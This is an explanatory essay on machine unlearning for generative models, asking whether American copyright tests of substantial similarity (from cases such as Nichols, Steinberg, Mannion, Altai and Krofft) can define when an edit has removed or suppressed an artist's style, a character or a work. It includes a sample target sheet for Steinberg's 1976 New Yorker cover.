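# Can legal tests of copying define success for style and content unlearning?

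## What unlearning removes and what copyright protects

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model, or the system around it, so that chosen training data or content no longer shapes its output. Engineers first pursued it to honour requests to delete personal data under European law. Developers of generative models may also edit them in response to complaints, such as a painter's complaint that an image generator imitates her style or a music publisher's that a chatbot recites its lyrics. American courts use a test called substantial similarity to decide whether a later work takes too much from an earlier one. The question is whether developers can also use that test to judge whether an edit has succeeded.

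### What a generative model learns

A generative model is a very large mathematical function. Its behaviour depends on numbers called parameters or weights, often billions of them, which start out random and are adjusted in small steps during training. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) explains the procedure for a language model with a sentence from Jane Austen. The training software gives the model the words "There are few", compares its prediction of the next word with Austen's, "people", and shifts the weights to make "people" more probable there. It repeats this at every position in the passage, then across an enormous collection of other texts.

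Many text-to-image models are diffusion models, which learn differently. As Ren, Xu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Copyright Protection in Generative AI*, software adds random noise to a training picture step by step until only noise is left, and a neural network learns to reverse the process. Training reduces the average squared difference, ‖ε − ε_θ‖², between the added noise ε and the network's estimate ε_θ. In a text-to-image model, the network also uses a caption to make this estimate, so what it removes depends on the words as well as the picture. To produce a new image, the system starts from pure noise and a user's prompt and subtracts the estimated noise until a picture is left.

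Neither exercise determines how general the learned patterns will be. The Copyright Office adopts an explanation from A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann, two scholars of AI and law, that some patterns are highly abstract, such as grammar, and some are so specific that the pattern is the training example itself. Researchers tested Meta's Llama 3 model on Noam Chomsky's nonsense sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". After "Colorless", the model gave "green" a probability of 20% and then each later word more than 90%. Machine-learning researchers call this memorization. By one published estimate, an older language model, GPT-J, had memorized at least 1% of its training set of more than 200 million documents.

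Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) point out in *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law* that people outside the field speak of image models "memorizing" an artist's style, whereas technical measures of memorization look for outputs that closely resemble particular training examples. Stylistic similarity needs a separate measure. A developer could therefore eliminate memorization in this technical sense and still face complaints from a painter whose style the model imitates.

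### Removal and suppression

Training spreads the effect of each example through the weights, so nobody can delete a picture from a model the way they would delete a row from a database. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), written by computer scientists and copyright lawyers, separates two goals that are both called unlearning. Removal takes away the influence of specific training examples. Suppression makes chosen content less likely to appear in outputs, even if the model still encodes it.

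Suppose a studio objects to a set of Spiderman images in the training data of an image model. In the strictest form of removal, the developer takes those images out and trains a new model from scratch on the remaining data, written D \ F, where D is the training set and F is the part to forget. Researchers often call this retrained model the gold standard. *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026) gives the classical definition of unlearning, which requires the edited model to behave, at least approximately, like one retrained on D \ F. *Erase Persona, Forget Lore* (2026), which presents a benchmark for copyright unlearning in models that handle both images and text, starts from the same ideal.

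Retraining is appealing because images left out of the training run cannot have influenced the weights, however poorly anyone understands what the weights encode. The guarantee covers only the listed examples, though, and a retrained model may still draw a passable Spiderman from other material. Retraining is also extremely expensive, because the developer discards all the earlier training. Some methods keep the exact guarantee with less retraining, but they work only if the developer organised the original training for that purpose, which rules out most existing models. Others adjust the weights directly, with a proof that, under stated assumptions, the result is close to a retrained model. According to Bogen and colleagues, nearly all of these were designed for classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels, and are hard to adapt to generative models.

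An output filter suppresses content without changing the image model. A second program checks each picture before the user sees it and blocks any that it classifies as Spiderman. To do this, the filter must itself have learned what Spiderman looks like, so the system as a whole still contains the information the studio wanted removed. Developers can also suppress content with hidden instructions. The Copyright Office cites a user's report from early 2024 of the instructions that guided ChatGPT's image requests, which apparently prohibited pictures in the style of artists whose latest work dated from after 1912.

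Developers can also suppress content by changing the model itself. Concept erasure, which edits an image model so that it no longer generates a named style, object or character, is mostly suppression of this kind. *Data Unlearning via Inverse Distillation* (2026) reports that when a whole class of images is targeted, requests for that class typically produce noise or something irrelevant, while the other classes keep their quality. This can look just like removal. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) points out that measuring outputs cannot show whether the information has left the model or just no longer appears in what it generates.

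Some researchers would rather not call suppression unlearning. *Position* argues that readers of a paper often cannot tell whether a method aims to match retraining or only to change a system's answers under one way of prompting it. That is a fair criticism of scientific claims. But suppression may be the more relevant goal for a copyright owner who objects to the model's output, depending on what the owner has to prove.

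### The steps of an infringement claim

American copyright covers original works of authorship fixed in a tangible form, such as a text, a picture or a recording. The owner's exclusive rights include reproducing the work and preparing adaptations of it. In *Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co., Inc.* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court stated that a claimant must prove ownership of a valid copyright and copying of original elements of the work. The second element requires both copying in fact, meaning that the later work derives from the earlier one and was not created independently, and substantial similarity, meaning that the later work takes enough protected expression to count as unlawful copying. Defences become relevant only after the claimant has established all of this.

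*Feist* shows that copying does not always infringe copyright. Rural, a telephone company in Kansas, refused to license its subscriber listings to Feist, a publisher of regional directories, and Feist used them anyway. Ownership was not in dispute, and there was little doubt that Feist had copied, since 1,309 listings in its directory matched Rural's, including four fictitious subscribers Rural had planted to catch copyists. Feist still won because names, towns and telephone numbers are facts, which Rural had not created, and the Court found nothing creative in listing them alphabetically.

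The same opinion gives a contrasting hypothetical in which two poets who know nothing of each other write identical poems. Neither has copied, so each can hold a copyright. Independent creation therefore rebuts a claim of infringement. With a generative model, the dispute over copying in fact will often depend on access, meaning whether the training data contained the work or something derived from it.

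Under section 102(b) of the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights*, copyright in a work never extends to an "idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle, or discovery", in whatever form the author presents it, so these remain free to copy. Lawyers call this the distinction between idea and expression, and it applies to every kind of work. The Supreme Court illustrated it with President Ford's autobiography, from which other writers could take the bare historical facts but not Ford's own descriptions of public figures. Similarly, any cartoonist may use the idea of a hero with the powers of a spider, but an in-copyright drawing of Spiderman contains protected expression. An artist's style is harder to classify because the word "style" covers both habits common to a genre and, in some cases, concrete choices that copyright protects.

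Fair use, the main defence, excuses some copying that would otherwise infringe. Courts decide it case by case, considering factors such as the purpose of the use and its effect on the market for the original. Bogen and colleagues expect courts to be less willing to accept the defence when a model output is substantially similar to an existing work, unless the output parodies or comments on that work. They add that none of the unlearning methods they describe can distinguish a fair use from an infringing substitute. Much of the difference depends on what a person does with the picture, which the model has no access to.

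The technical and legal terms partly correspond. Removal and copying in fact both concern where an output came from, while suppression and substantial similarity concern what it contains. An evaluator who looks only at outputs is assessing suppression, so the relevant legal test is substantial similarity.

### What a success criterion must do

Judging whether an unlearning method works requires a criterion for success, and most current criteria come from engineering. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026), a study of infringement under EU law, observes that unlearning benchmarks concentrate on verbatim memorization and measure success by exact matches or high overlap with the original text. These measures would catch a chatbot reciting a lyric but miss a close paraphrase, and they don't apply to a picture of a protected character in a new pose. The right of reproduction,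 by contrast, covers copies that differ significantly from the original, as long as they remain substantially similar to it.

Unlearning edits are also often made in response to legal complaints, and the parties to a lawsuit have a direct interest in whether the edit keeps working. In January 2025, the publisher Concord Music Group and the AI company Anthropic agreed to a court order under which Anthropic would maintain guardrails against infringing outputs. The order also provided for later disputes over how well the guardrails worked. Because such disputes may arise, the legal test of copying seems like a natural standard for successful unlearning.

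Legal tests of copying may be hard to adapt into a criterion for unlearning. Cooper and colleagues note that courts decide case by case and weigh the context, while machine-learning practitioners look for a metric they can apply to every case in the same way. Bogen and colleagues go further, arguing that no notion of similarity would let a program determine comprehensively which works are substantially similar in the legal sense. This objection is serious, but a criterion can be useful without being a complete statement of the law. It has to specify its target, give the same answer when repeated, apply to thousands of outputs, and catch both too little and too much removal.

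The target is the evaluator's written definition of what a request asks to have removed. Requests rarely define this clearly themselves. In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) consider someone who wants a language model to stop reproducing a song or a book but does not know which documents, quotations or near-duplicates in the training data support that behaviour. When they took the obvious approach and selected the data to forget by shared wording or exact matches, suppression was often weak. The request can also be ambiguous. *Position* gives the example of "forget Stephen King", which could refer to facts about King's life, his books, quotations from them or discussion of the film adaptations. Copyright law does at least distinguish among these, since it protects the text of the novels but not the biographical facts.

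Repetition matters because a model's outputs vary. The model samples at random, so the same prompt can yield a different picture each time, and two models trained on identical data may produce noticeably different pictures. If judges also disagree about a given picture, or the same judge reaches a different verdict a week later, an improvement in the score may have nothing to do with the edit.

Suppression makes content less likely without making it impossible, so success depends on how often the content still appears. Because a handful of outputs gives a poor estimate of how often a rare event occurs, evaluators need a large sample. A court can spend months comparing one accused work with one earlier work, but an evaluator has to judge several thousand images and repeat the process after every change to the model.

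A test of unlearning has to count both too little removal and too much. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* cites evidence that standard metrics overstate forgetting, because a model can pass tests on the texts listed for removal and still reproduce material derived from them, such as fan fiction. Over-removal is the loss of lawful output as a side effect. Bogen and colleagues imagine a developer who strips from the training data everything about comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue, and the human form. The model would probably lose Spiderman, along with most of what people use an image model for. A criterion that counted only infringing outputs would give a perfect score even to a model that produced only noise, since noise infringes no one's copyright.

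## Deciding which parts of a style, character or work are protected

Before scoring any outputs, an evaluator has to write down what the complainant could own. A request to remove an artist or a character usually covers both protected expression and elements that anyone may use. American judges have long separated the two in disputes between human authors, and an evaluator can borrow their method and many of their results, though those results are least certain for style.

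### The ladder of abstractions

The method comes from *Nichols v. Universal Pictures* (1930), decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. Anne Nichols had written *Abie's Irish Rose*, a hit play in which a Jewish merchant's son secretly marries an Irish Catholic girl and the two fathers quarrel until grandchildren reconcile them. Universal's film *The Cohens and the Kellys* also had feuding Jewish and Irish fathers, a secret marriage, a grandchild and a reconciliation.

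Judge Learned Hand reasoned that copyright must protect more than the exact text, or a plagiarist could escape by making trivial changes. But once a claim goes beyond the text, there are many ways to describe what the defendant took. A description of a play becomes more general as it leaves out more incidents, until it only states the play's subject or gives its title. Somewhere in this series, the description stops covering the author's expression and covers only her ideas, but Hand wrote that "nobody has ever been able to fix that boundary, and nobody ever can."

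Hand still found the case easy. In the play, the fathers fight over religion and make peace out of pride in their grandchildren. In the film, religion plays no part, and they make peace after one father honestly gives up a fortune that belongs to the other. The remaining similarities were too general for anyone to own, like the outline of *Romeo and Juliet*. Nichols had also submitted a chart that matched the characters by their emotions, such as love and anger, but Hand dismissed these labels as too general to be useful. An evaluator who defines an illustrator's style as "whimsical" or "dreamy" is also using labels that are too general.

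The series also works for pictures, though less easily. Saul Steinberg's cover for *The New Yorker* of March 29, 1976 is a good example because it was later the subject of a lawsuit. It shows a few blocks of Manhattan in detail, with the rest of the world squeezed into the space beyond the Hudson River.

| Rung | Description of the picture | Who may use it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A city view | Anyone |
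| 2 | The world as a self-centred New Yorker sees it | Anyone |
| 3 | One city in close detail, with everywhere else shrinking towards the horizon | Probably anyone |
| 4 | A bird's-eye view straight down a wide two-way street, across two avenues to a river, with four detailed blocks in the lower half, a red strip for the horizon and a band of blue wash for the sky | Uncertain if copied without rung 5 |
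| 5 | These invented façades, water towers and cars, in this arrangement and this sketchy line, with these shadows and this spiky hand lettering | Only the copyright owner, unless a defence applies |

### Style as an ingredient of expression

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York decided the lawsuit, *Steinberg v. Columbia Pictures Industries, Inc.*, in 1987. Columbia had advertised *Moscow on the Hudson*, a film about a Russian who defects in New York, with a poster of the three main characters in front of a bird's-eye view of Manhattan. The view ran east across the Atlantic to a cluster of Russian buildings on the horizon. Columbia's art director had bought a poster of Steinberg's picture, hung it in his office and told the illustrator to use it. Without a trial, Judge Louis Stanton ruled for Steinberg on copying.

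Nobody disputed that Columbia could use the idea on rung 2. Rung 3 is probably unprotected too, because other artists had made many posters of other places in the same manner, and Stanton thought these were at most derived from Steinberg's idea, since none closely copied the drawing. Columbia's poster resembled the drawing on lower rungs as well. Stanton wrote that "style is one ingredient of 'expression'" and treated the obvious stylistic resemblance as significant. He listed the sketchy, whimsical drawing, the loss of detail with distance, the blue wash and the red horizon.

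Stanton found the strongest similarity in the city blocks. Columbia argued that any picture of New York streets would contain buildings, cars, lampposts and water towers. Stanton agreed, but said Steinberg's complaint was that Columbia had copied the way he drew them. Looking down a two-way cross street was a choice, particularly since most cross streets in New York are one-way. Steinberg had invented his buildings, so the two artists could not simply have drawn the same real ones, and Columbia's illustrator had reproduced the mistakes in Steinberg's shadows. The spiky lettering was connected with New York only through Steinberg.

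*Steinberg* supports counting stylistic choices as part of what a particular picture expresses, but it gives much weaker support to a right to the style on its own. Columbia's poster shared a great deal besides the style, so Stanton did not have to decide whether the sketchy line and lettering would have infringed in a picture of, say, a kitchen. In a footnote, he cited an earlier decision that lets an artist use another's subject and style as long as he does not substantially copy the specific expression.

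### Realistic paintings and photographs

An artist who aims at accuracy makes fewer choices that copyright can protect. In 1972 Albert Earl Gilbert painted a watercolour of cardinals for a client, using slides, sketches and stuffed birds, according to LexPlug's case summary, *Franklin Mint Corp. v. National Wildlife Art Exchange, Inc*. He gave up the copyright and later painted cardinals again for the Franklin Mint, and the copyright's new owner sued. In 1978 the Third Circuit, another federal appeals court, found no infringement.

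*Elements of Style* (Sobel, 2024), a law review article on copyright and AI imitation, explains the court's reasoning. A painter of birds has to get the plumage, anatomy and posture right, so the expression largely coincides with the subject and the copyright is weak. The court contrasted this with Monet's paintings of the effect of light on Rouen Cathedral, where an ordinary viewer could more easily distinguish the painter's contribution from the building.

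Following the copyright scholar Rebecca Tushnet, Sobel objects that realism is also a style. No living cardinal is motionless and shadowless on a white background, and viewers overlook these conventions only because they are used to them. His point about art is convincing, but a court that follows *Franklin Mint* will still give a realistic painting narrow protection. An evaluator should therefore list close copies of a particular bird painting as protected and accurate pictures of the species as free. The case also shows a practical problem with owning styles, because if the copyright in one painting had covered Gilbert's style, he could have lost the right to keep painting in that style by selling a single picture.

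Photographs raise a more basic doubt about the ladder. In *Mannion v. Coors Brewing Co* (2005), decided by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, the photographer Jonathan Mannion sued over a beer advertisement. He had photographed the basketball player Kevin Garnett, dressed in a white T-shirt and a great deal of jewellery, from below against a cloudy sky. An advertising agency obtained permission to use the picture in a mock-up for Coors. The final billboard used a photograph of a different man with similar clothes, jewellery, pose, lighting and sky. Coors argued that it had taken only the idea of a young Black man in a white T-shirt and jewellery.

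Judge Lewis Kaplan replied that a picture has no single idea. His example was a photograph from an earlier case, which showed a businessman's shoes at the edge of a tall building, with the street far below. The idea could be a businessman thinking of jumping, the same scene from the man's own viewpoint, or the despair that office life can cause. If the idea includes the viewpoint, then a second photograph from that viewpoint shares only the idea. Under either of the other descriptions, the second photographer has copied the first photographer's choice, because there were many other ways to show the scene. The verdict therefore depends on which description the judge chooses. Kaplan concluded that the distinction between idea and expression is useless in photography and probably in the other visual arts. He also cited a fellow judge's warning that Hand never meant his series of abstractions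 as a test.

Kaplan suggested asking instead where a photograph's originality comes from:

- Rendition covers the angle, light, exposure and similar effects. Others may photograph the same subject, but they may not copy this image of it.
- Timing covers the decision to press the shutter at a particular moment. It also protects the image and leaves the subject free, so anyone can photograph a bear catching a salmon.
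- Creation of the subject applies when the photographer arranged the scene. Copyright then extends to the scene itself, which others may not restage.

Mannion could claim the arrangement of man, sky, clothes and jewellery, together with the angle and lighting, but not Garnett's face or a cloudy sky. Kaplan held that a reasonable jury could decide either way on whether the billboard was too similar, so neither side won without a trial.

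An evaluator can use these headings for any image of a staged scene. *Mannion* is also a good reason to finish the list before looking at the edited model's outputs, because someone who writes it afterwards can choose a level of description that makes the edit pass.

### The dispute over owning a style

Defenders of AI image generators often say that style cannot be copyrighted. Sobel quotes Andres Guadamuz, a copyright scholar based in Britain, who says that "a style is more of an idea" and that protecting it could create monopolies. Matthew Sag, an American law professor, compares a generative model to papier-mâché made from printed pages, which may show traces of the text but has no meaningful similarity to any of the original works. Sag adds that copyright protects individual works, not an artist's whole output.

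Sobel considers the slogan that copyright doesn't protect style close to meaningless, because "style" is so broad a word and courts tend to apply it to things they have already decided not to protect. He defines an artist's style as the cumulative effect of many separate expressive choices. Each choice may be free to copy, but American courts accept that an original combination of unprotected elements can itself be protected, and Sobel sees no reason to exclude stylistic combinations. He also replies to the comparison between training a model and making papier-mâché from newspaper. Blank paper works as well as newsprint for papier-mâché, he argues, but a model trained on blank pages would be useless.

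Sobel's main example is Hollie Mengert, an illustrator in the animation industry. In October 2022, a Reddit user announced a version of the image model Stable Diffusion that imitated her work. He had fine-tuned the model on 32 of her illustrations, meaning that he had continued its training on that small, chosen set. Sobel reproduces four of her pictures beside four of the model's. The compositions clearly differ, but the resemblance is easy to see. Sobel thinks copyright law might treat this kind of similarity as infringement, though he says such a claim would be far from certain to succeed.

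The best-known disagreement among judges on this question is *Williams v. Gaye* (2018), in which the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld most of a jury verdict that "Blurred Lines" infringed Marvin Gaye's "Got To Give It Up". According to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Williams v. Gaye* (2018), the majority gave Gaye's song broad protection because composers are not confined to a narrow range of expression. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen dissented, accusing her colleagues of letting Gaye's family copyright a musical style. JD Supra reports that she saw no objective similarity between the songs, which differed in melody, harmony and rhythm. The majority replied, as quoted in Jones Day's *Blurred Lines Between Inspiration and Infringement* (2018), that its decision "does not grant license to copyright a musical style or 'groove.'"

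Haynes Boone's *The Blurred Line Between Inspiration and Infringement* points out that the majority in *Williams* relied heavily on procedure and gave almost no guidance on the line between inspiration and copying. Proskauer's *Led Zeppelin Ruling Is Already Affecting Copyright Litigation* adds that a later decision on "Stairway to Heaven" appeared to move music cases in a different direction. An evaluator could cite *Williams* as a sign that juries respond to overall feel, but not as authority for listing a groove as protected.

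#### Looking across several works

Even if a combination of stylistic choices can be protected, claimants normally have to show that the accused picture is substantially similar to one particular earlier picture. The painter Maya Hayuk sued Starbucks over advertisements with bright, overlapping shapes like those in her paintings, relying on the feel of several paintings together. In 2016 a New York court dismissed the claim, telling her to identify a particular painting and suggesting that she was really trying to own her style. In *Kroencke v. General Motors* (2003), another New York court had refused to compare an advertisement with an artist's works as a group when the works had little in common beyond style.

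Sobel answers that courts sometimes consider several works together. The Second Circuit added together what a book of 643 trivia questions had taken from 84 episodes of *Seinfeld*, even though each episode had its own copyright. Another court treated the seven Harry Potter novels as a whole when it assessed an unofficial encyclopedia. Sobel also notes that no appeals court has issued a binding opinion endorsing the rule against combining works of visual art.

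These examples show that the rule has exceptions, but they are not very close to Mengert's situation. *Seinfeld* is a continuous series, and the judge in the Harry Potter case relied on the novels telling one story. An illustrator's separate pictures usually have no such connection. *Nimmer on Copyright*, a leading treatise, warns that the more works a claimant can combine, the more new expression the claim will block. For now, a style that appears only across a body of work belongs among the disputed items.

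In its May 2025 report on training, the U.S. Copyright Office accepts that copyright does not protect style as such. But it argues that stylistic imitation can hurt an artist's market even when no output is substantially similar to a particular work, and that courts should consider this harm when deciding whether training was fair use. The Office acknowledges that this argument is untested. The argument concerns the developer's defence for copying works during training and does not change the test for whether an output infringes, so it gives an evaluator no reason to list style in general as protected.

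Courts in other countries may differ on which parts of a work are protected. Mahajan, in *'Create an Image in ____ Style'*, discusses an injunction the Delhi High Court granted to the fashion designer Rahul Mishra over motifs of a tigress. The order does not clearly address whether style is protected, but Mahajan believes the court relied on Mishra's way of drawing the animal and its surroundings. She thinks American courts might have decided differently, because they often protect pictures of animals only against nearly exact copies.

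### Characters

Copyright protects characters more strongly than styles. Hand suggested in *Nichols* that imitating a character closely enough might infringe, even if the plot is new. Less developed characters get less protection. If *Twelfth Night* were in copyright, a writer could still invent a vain steward who falls in love with his mistress, but perhaps could not closely imitate Malvolio.

The Ninth Circuit turned this into a test in *DC Comics v. Towle* (2015), which asked whether the publisher of Batman held a copyright in the Batmobile. The car had looked quite different in the comic books, a television series and a film. As Sobel sets out the test, a character must:

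1. have physical as well as conceptual qualities;
2. be delineated clearly enough to be recognisable as the same character wherever it appears; and
3. be especially distinctive, with some unique elements of expression, and not a stock figure.

The Batmobile passed the test for protection as a character. Its appearance could change as long as it kept consistent, identifiable traits. The court looked for those traits across the comics, the series and the film, but New York courts have refused to look across a painter's works in the same way. Sag has observed that an owner who bases a claim on a character does not have to say which work the defendant copied.

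An evaluator's list of protected elements for a painting describes one comparison work, so a new composition may fall outside it. For a character such as Spiderman, the list should describe the recurring costume and other distinctive traits, which an output can match even in a pose or setting that no artist has drawn before.

A careless list of traits can still be too broad. In a 1995 case, a California court held that James Bond was a protected character and stopped Honda from broadcasting a commercial with a similar hero. The shared features included a tuxedo, a dry wit, a beautiful companion and a grotesque villain. Sobel finds that conclusion unconvincing, and *Nimmer* warns that it could give one studio control over suave spies with gadgets. An evaluator who used the same features would penalise a model for generating almost any spy film. These features belong in the unprotected column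 unless they appear with something specific to Bond.

### How specific a combination must be

Sobel's argument depends on the rule that a combination of individually unprotected elements can be protected. The Ninth Circuit's *Yonay v. Paramount Pictures Corp* (2026) confirms the rule and shows how hard it is to satisfy. In 1983, Ehud Yonay published "Top Guns", a magazine article about the U.S. Navy's school for fighter pilots. Paramount bought the rights and made *Top Gun*. Yonay's widow and son later recovered the copyright, and they sued after Paramount released *Top Gun: Maverick* in 2022.

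The court wrote that "what is protected is not similar, and what is similar is not protected." It accepted that the article contained plenty of original expression, especially its vivid phrasing and unusual structure, but none of that was in the film. For instance, the article compares a fighter plane's wings to an eagle's, while the film just shows a plane whose wings move, as the real one's do. The family also claimed that people in both works spoke in a way that was "droll, idiomatic, techy, and charmingly unguarded", but the court considered this too general to protect, even if accurate.

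The family then argued that the combination of elements was protected. This theory requires the elements to be numerous enough, and their selection and arrangement original enough, to make up an original work. The defendant's work must also share that arrangement. The judges emphasised that even a long list of important matching elements does not show this, because the two works must share a particular, coherent pattern. The family pointed to characters with contradictory traits and to beautiful flying scenes that suddenly turn violent. The court regarded these as abstract ideas, which anyone may use, even in combination.

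The rulings on expert witnesses are useful to anyone preparing an unlearning target. The family's expert, a screenwriter and film professor, compared the works without first removing the facts and ideas, and said "maybe nothing" in the article was unprotected by copyright. The trial judge excluded his evidence as unhelpful, and the Ninth Circuit agreed. Paramount's expert, a former instructor at the school, was allowed to testify about which parts of the article were factually accurate. An evaluator who shows raters a set of an artist's pictures and asks only whether the outputs look similar makes the same mistake as the screenwriter, because the unprotected elements have not been removed from the comparison.

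IP Update's *Top Gun and all that jazz* (2026) describes the decision as a strict application of filtration, the step in which a court sets aside unprotected elements before comparing two works. In July 2026, the family asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, arguing in the *Yonay Petition* (2026) that appeals courts are divided and that the Ninth Circuit's approach burdens copyright owners' right to a jury.

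Under this decision, a claim by Mengert based on "flat colours, rounded faces and large eyes" would probably fail, because that is only a list of elements. But much of what the court filtered out of the Yonay heirs' claim consisted of facts about a real school. An illustrator who invents her subjects would have fewer facts filtered out, so a claim might survive if it described precisely enough how her choices fit together in a particular picture.

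### A sample target sheet

Suppose the owner of Steinberg's copyright asks a developer to stop an image model from reproducing the 1976 cover and "the Steinberg style". The sheet below uses that cover as the comparison work and sorts its elements using the decisions above. Each entry in the protected column describes only part of the drawing, so an output that copies just one of those parts may not copy enough to infringe.

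The unprotected column lists things the model should still be able to draw after the edit. The evaluator should separately count outputs that match only an entry in the disputed column, so that readers can see how much the score depends on an unsettled point of law.

| Protected | Unprotected | Disputed |
|---|---|---|
| The four city blocks as Steinberg drew them, with his invented façades and their ornaments | Manhattan's real streets and buildings; cars, pedestrians, lampposts and water towers as subjects | The same arrangement of blocks with entirely different buildings |
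| The view down the two-way street to the river, together with the layout and details of the drawing | Bird's-eye views; the idea of a city that sees itself as the centre of the world | The same viewpoint and layout applied to another city |
| The red horizon and blue wash as parts of this composition | Thin bands of colour as a general technique | The two bands with Steinberg's line and lettering on an unrelated subject |
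| The spiky hand lettering as it appears in the drawing | Place names; the typeface of the magazine's title | The lettering alone, in a picture with nothing else in common |
| The sketchy line as used to draw these particular buildings and shadows | Sketchy or whimsical drawing in general | A combination of choices found across many Steinberg drawings but not complete in any one of them |

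## How courts decide that too much was copied

A target sheet lists the elements an evaluator should look for in an output, but not how many of them the output may contain before it copies too much. American courts have several procedures for deciding this. Which one a court uses depends on the region, the kind of work and how much of the work copyright protects, and two procedures can give different results for the same pair of pictures.

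### Experts for copying, ordinary listeners for taking too much

Most of these procedures build on *Arnstein v. Porter* (1946), a Second Circuit decision. Ira Arnstein, a songwriter, claimed that Cole Porter had copied his songs in several hits, including "Night and Day" and "Begin the Beguine". Judge Jerome Frank split the claim into two questions and set different rules of evidence for each.

1. Did the defendant copy? Unless the defendant admits it, the claimant needs evidence of access to the earlier work and similarities that suggest copying. Experts may take both works apart to help the jury. Without evidence of access, the similarities must be so striking that they rule out independent creation.
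2. Did the defendant take too much? The jurors now listen as ordinary members of the audience. They decide whether the defendant took so much of what pleases lay listeners that he wrongfully appropriated something of the claimant's. Frank considered expert analysis irrelevant here.

Frank relied on lay listeners because he thought the law protected the income a composer could earn from the public's enjoyment of the music, not the composer's reputation among musicians.

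Charles Cronin, who comments on the case in a George Washington University archive of music disputes, finds that the songs share only an occasional similar motif, such as four opening notes. Frank still sent the case to trial, because courts then required one if there was the slightest doubt about the facts, and Porter won. Judge Charles Clark dissented. In Cronin's summary, Clark thought Frank had the rules backwards, because experts should also be able to help the court work out what copyright protects.

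An evaluator who measures suppression starts at the second question, on which *Arnstein* allows no expert help.

### The extrinsic and intrinsic tests

In 1970, an advertising agency approached Sid and Marty Krofft about basing a McDonald's campaign on *H. R. Pufnstuf*, their children's television show set on an island with moving trees and talking books. The agency later falsely told them that it had cancelled the campaign, and it hired former Krofft employees to design the costumes and sets. The Kroffts sued over the resulting McDonaldland commercials, and a jury awarded them $50,000.

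In *Sid & Marty Krofft Television Productions, Inc. v. McDonald's Corporation*, Judge James Carter (1977) of the Ninth Circuit upheld the finding of infringement and divided substantial similarity into two stages. The extrinsic test established whether the works shared an idea, using criteria that could be listed, such as the type of artwork, the materials, the subject and the setting. Experts could testify, and a judge could often decide the matter without a jury. The intrinsic test established whether the works also expressed the idea in a similar way. It depended on an ordinary reasonable person's response, without expert testimony or detailed analysis.

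McDonald's accepted that it had copied the idea of a fantasyland full of fanciful characters, but argued that the details differed. Pufnstuf wore a dragon suit and a cummerbund, while Mayor McCheese wore pink tails and a diplomat's sash. Carter doubted that ordinary people would notice these differences, especially children, who were the audience for both works. He concluded that the commercials had captured the show's "total concept and feel", a phrase from a 1970 case about greeting cards.

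The two stages no longer work as Carter described them. Judge Anthony Johnstone traces the change in his separate opinion in the Ninth Circuit's *Sedlik v. Von Drachenberg* (2026). Courts kept adding criteria to the extrinsic test until it covered nearly everything concrete in a work, including theme and mood. In *Shaw v. Lindheim* (1990), the Ninth Circuit therefore redefined the test as an objective comparison of expression. That left little to decide under the intrinsic test, which the judges in *Shaw* described as "virtually devoid of analysis".

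Under the current version of the test, the extrinsic comparison covers only what remains after filtration. Experts may assist, and the judge can end the case if too little matches. Otherwise the jury also compares the works as wholes and decides whether their total concept and feel is substantially similar. The claimant has to succeed at both stages, so jurors can reject a claim on overall impression even when the protected elements match closely.

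### Abstraction, filtration and comparison

The Second Circuit developed a more analytical procedure for software in *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992). A programmer at Altai had used code from Computer Associates, his former employer, in about 30% of a program called OSCAR. When Altai's managers found out, they had eight other programmers rewrite the program without access to the copied code. The appeal concerned the rewritten version, which no longer contained the copied lines but had a similar structure. The court set out three steps:

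1. Abstraction. The court describes the earlier program at several levels, from individual instructions up to its overall purpose, much as Learned Hand did with the plot of a play.
2. Filtration. At each level, the court removes ideas, choices that efficiency dictates, choices that outside requirements dictate (such as compatibility with a particular computer) and material in the public domain.
3. Comparison. The court checks whether the later program copied any of the protected expression that is left, and how important the copied part is to the earlier program as a whole.

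The rewritten OSCAR did not infringe. The court also departed from *Arnstein* by letting trial judges hear experts on the final comparison, because ordinary people have little basis for forming an impression of computer code.

This procedure leaves a written record, so someone who disagrees with the result can point to an element that the court should have removed or kept, which nobody can do with a juror's impression. But the procedure still doesn't specify how many matching elements are too many.

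### Works with little protected content

An ordinary viewer may find two works similar because they share something neither artist owns. In *Folio Impressions v. Byer California* (1991), the Second Circuit considered a fabric with roses on a public-domain background. The court required a "more discerning" observer, who ignores the unprotected background and compares the rest.

Taken too far, that approach would leave almost nothing to compare. In *Knitwaves v. Lollytogs* (1995), a case about children's sweaters with leaf and squirrel designs, the same court warned against comparing only the elements that are individually protectable. A designer's selection and arrangement of elements can also be original, and the court found that the defendant's sweaters infringed. The discerning observer therefore has to discount the unprotected elements but still judge how they are combined. Although this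 is easy to state as an instruction, it is hard to check whether someone has followed it.

Some works have so little protected expression that only a nearly identical copy infringes. Carter explained in *Krofft* that courts may require near-identity where a work's idea and its expression are indistinguishable. Under a looser standard, he warned, the owner of a copyright in a cheap plaster nude could sue over any similar statue, which would put later sculptors at risk because most plaster nudes look alike. In *Satava v. Lowry* (2003), the Ninth Circuit applied similar reasoning to lifelike glass jellyfish. The sculptor could not stop others from making jellyfish in clear glass, and his copyright covered only virtually identical copying.

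How similar an output must be to infringe therefore depends on the work it is compared with. An output that would infringe a drawing full of invented details might be lawful if it resembled a realistic watercolour of cardinals just as closely. An evaluator who applies one similarity threshold to a mixed set of works will be too strict with some outputs and too lenient with others.

### One pair of pictures under two tests

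Suppose the target is again Saul Steinberg's 1976 *New Yorker* cover. After the edit, a user asks the image model for a view of New York, and it produces a gloomy night scene in what looks like thick oil paint. The lower half copies Steinberg's four city blocks, including his invented façades and the placement of his water towers and cars. The lettering and the red horizon are missing, and fog hides everything beyond the river.

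*Altai* concerned software, but its steps also work for a picture. The evaluator describes the cover at several levels of abstraction and removes the idea of a self-centred city, the real geography of Manhattan, and cars and water towers as subjects. Steinberg's invented buildings and their arrangement remain. The output contains almost all of them, and they fill half of his drawing, so the output is probably substantially similar.

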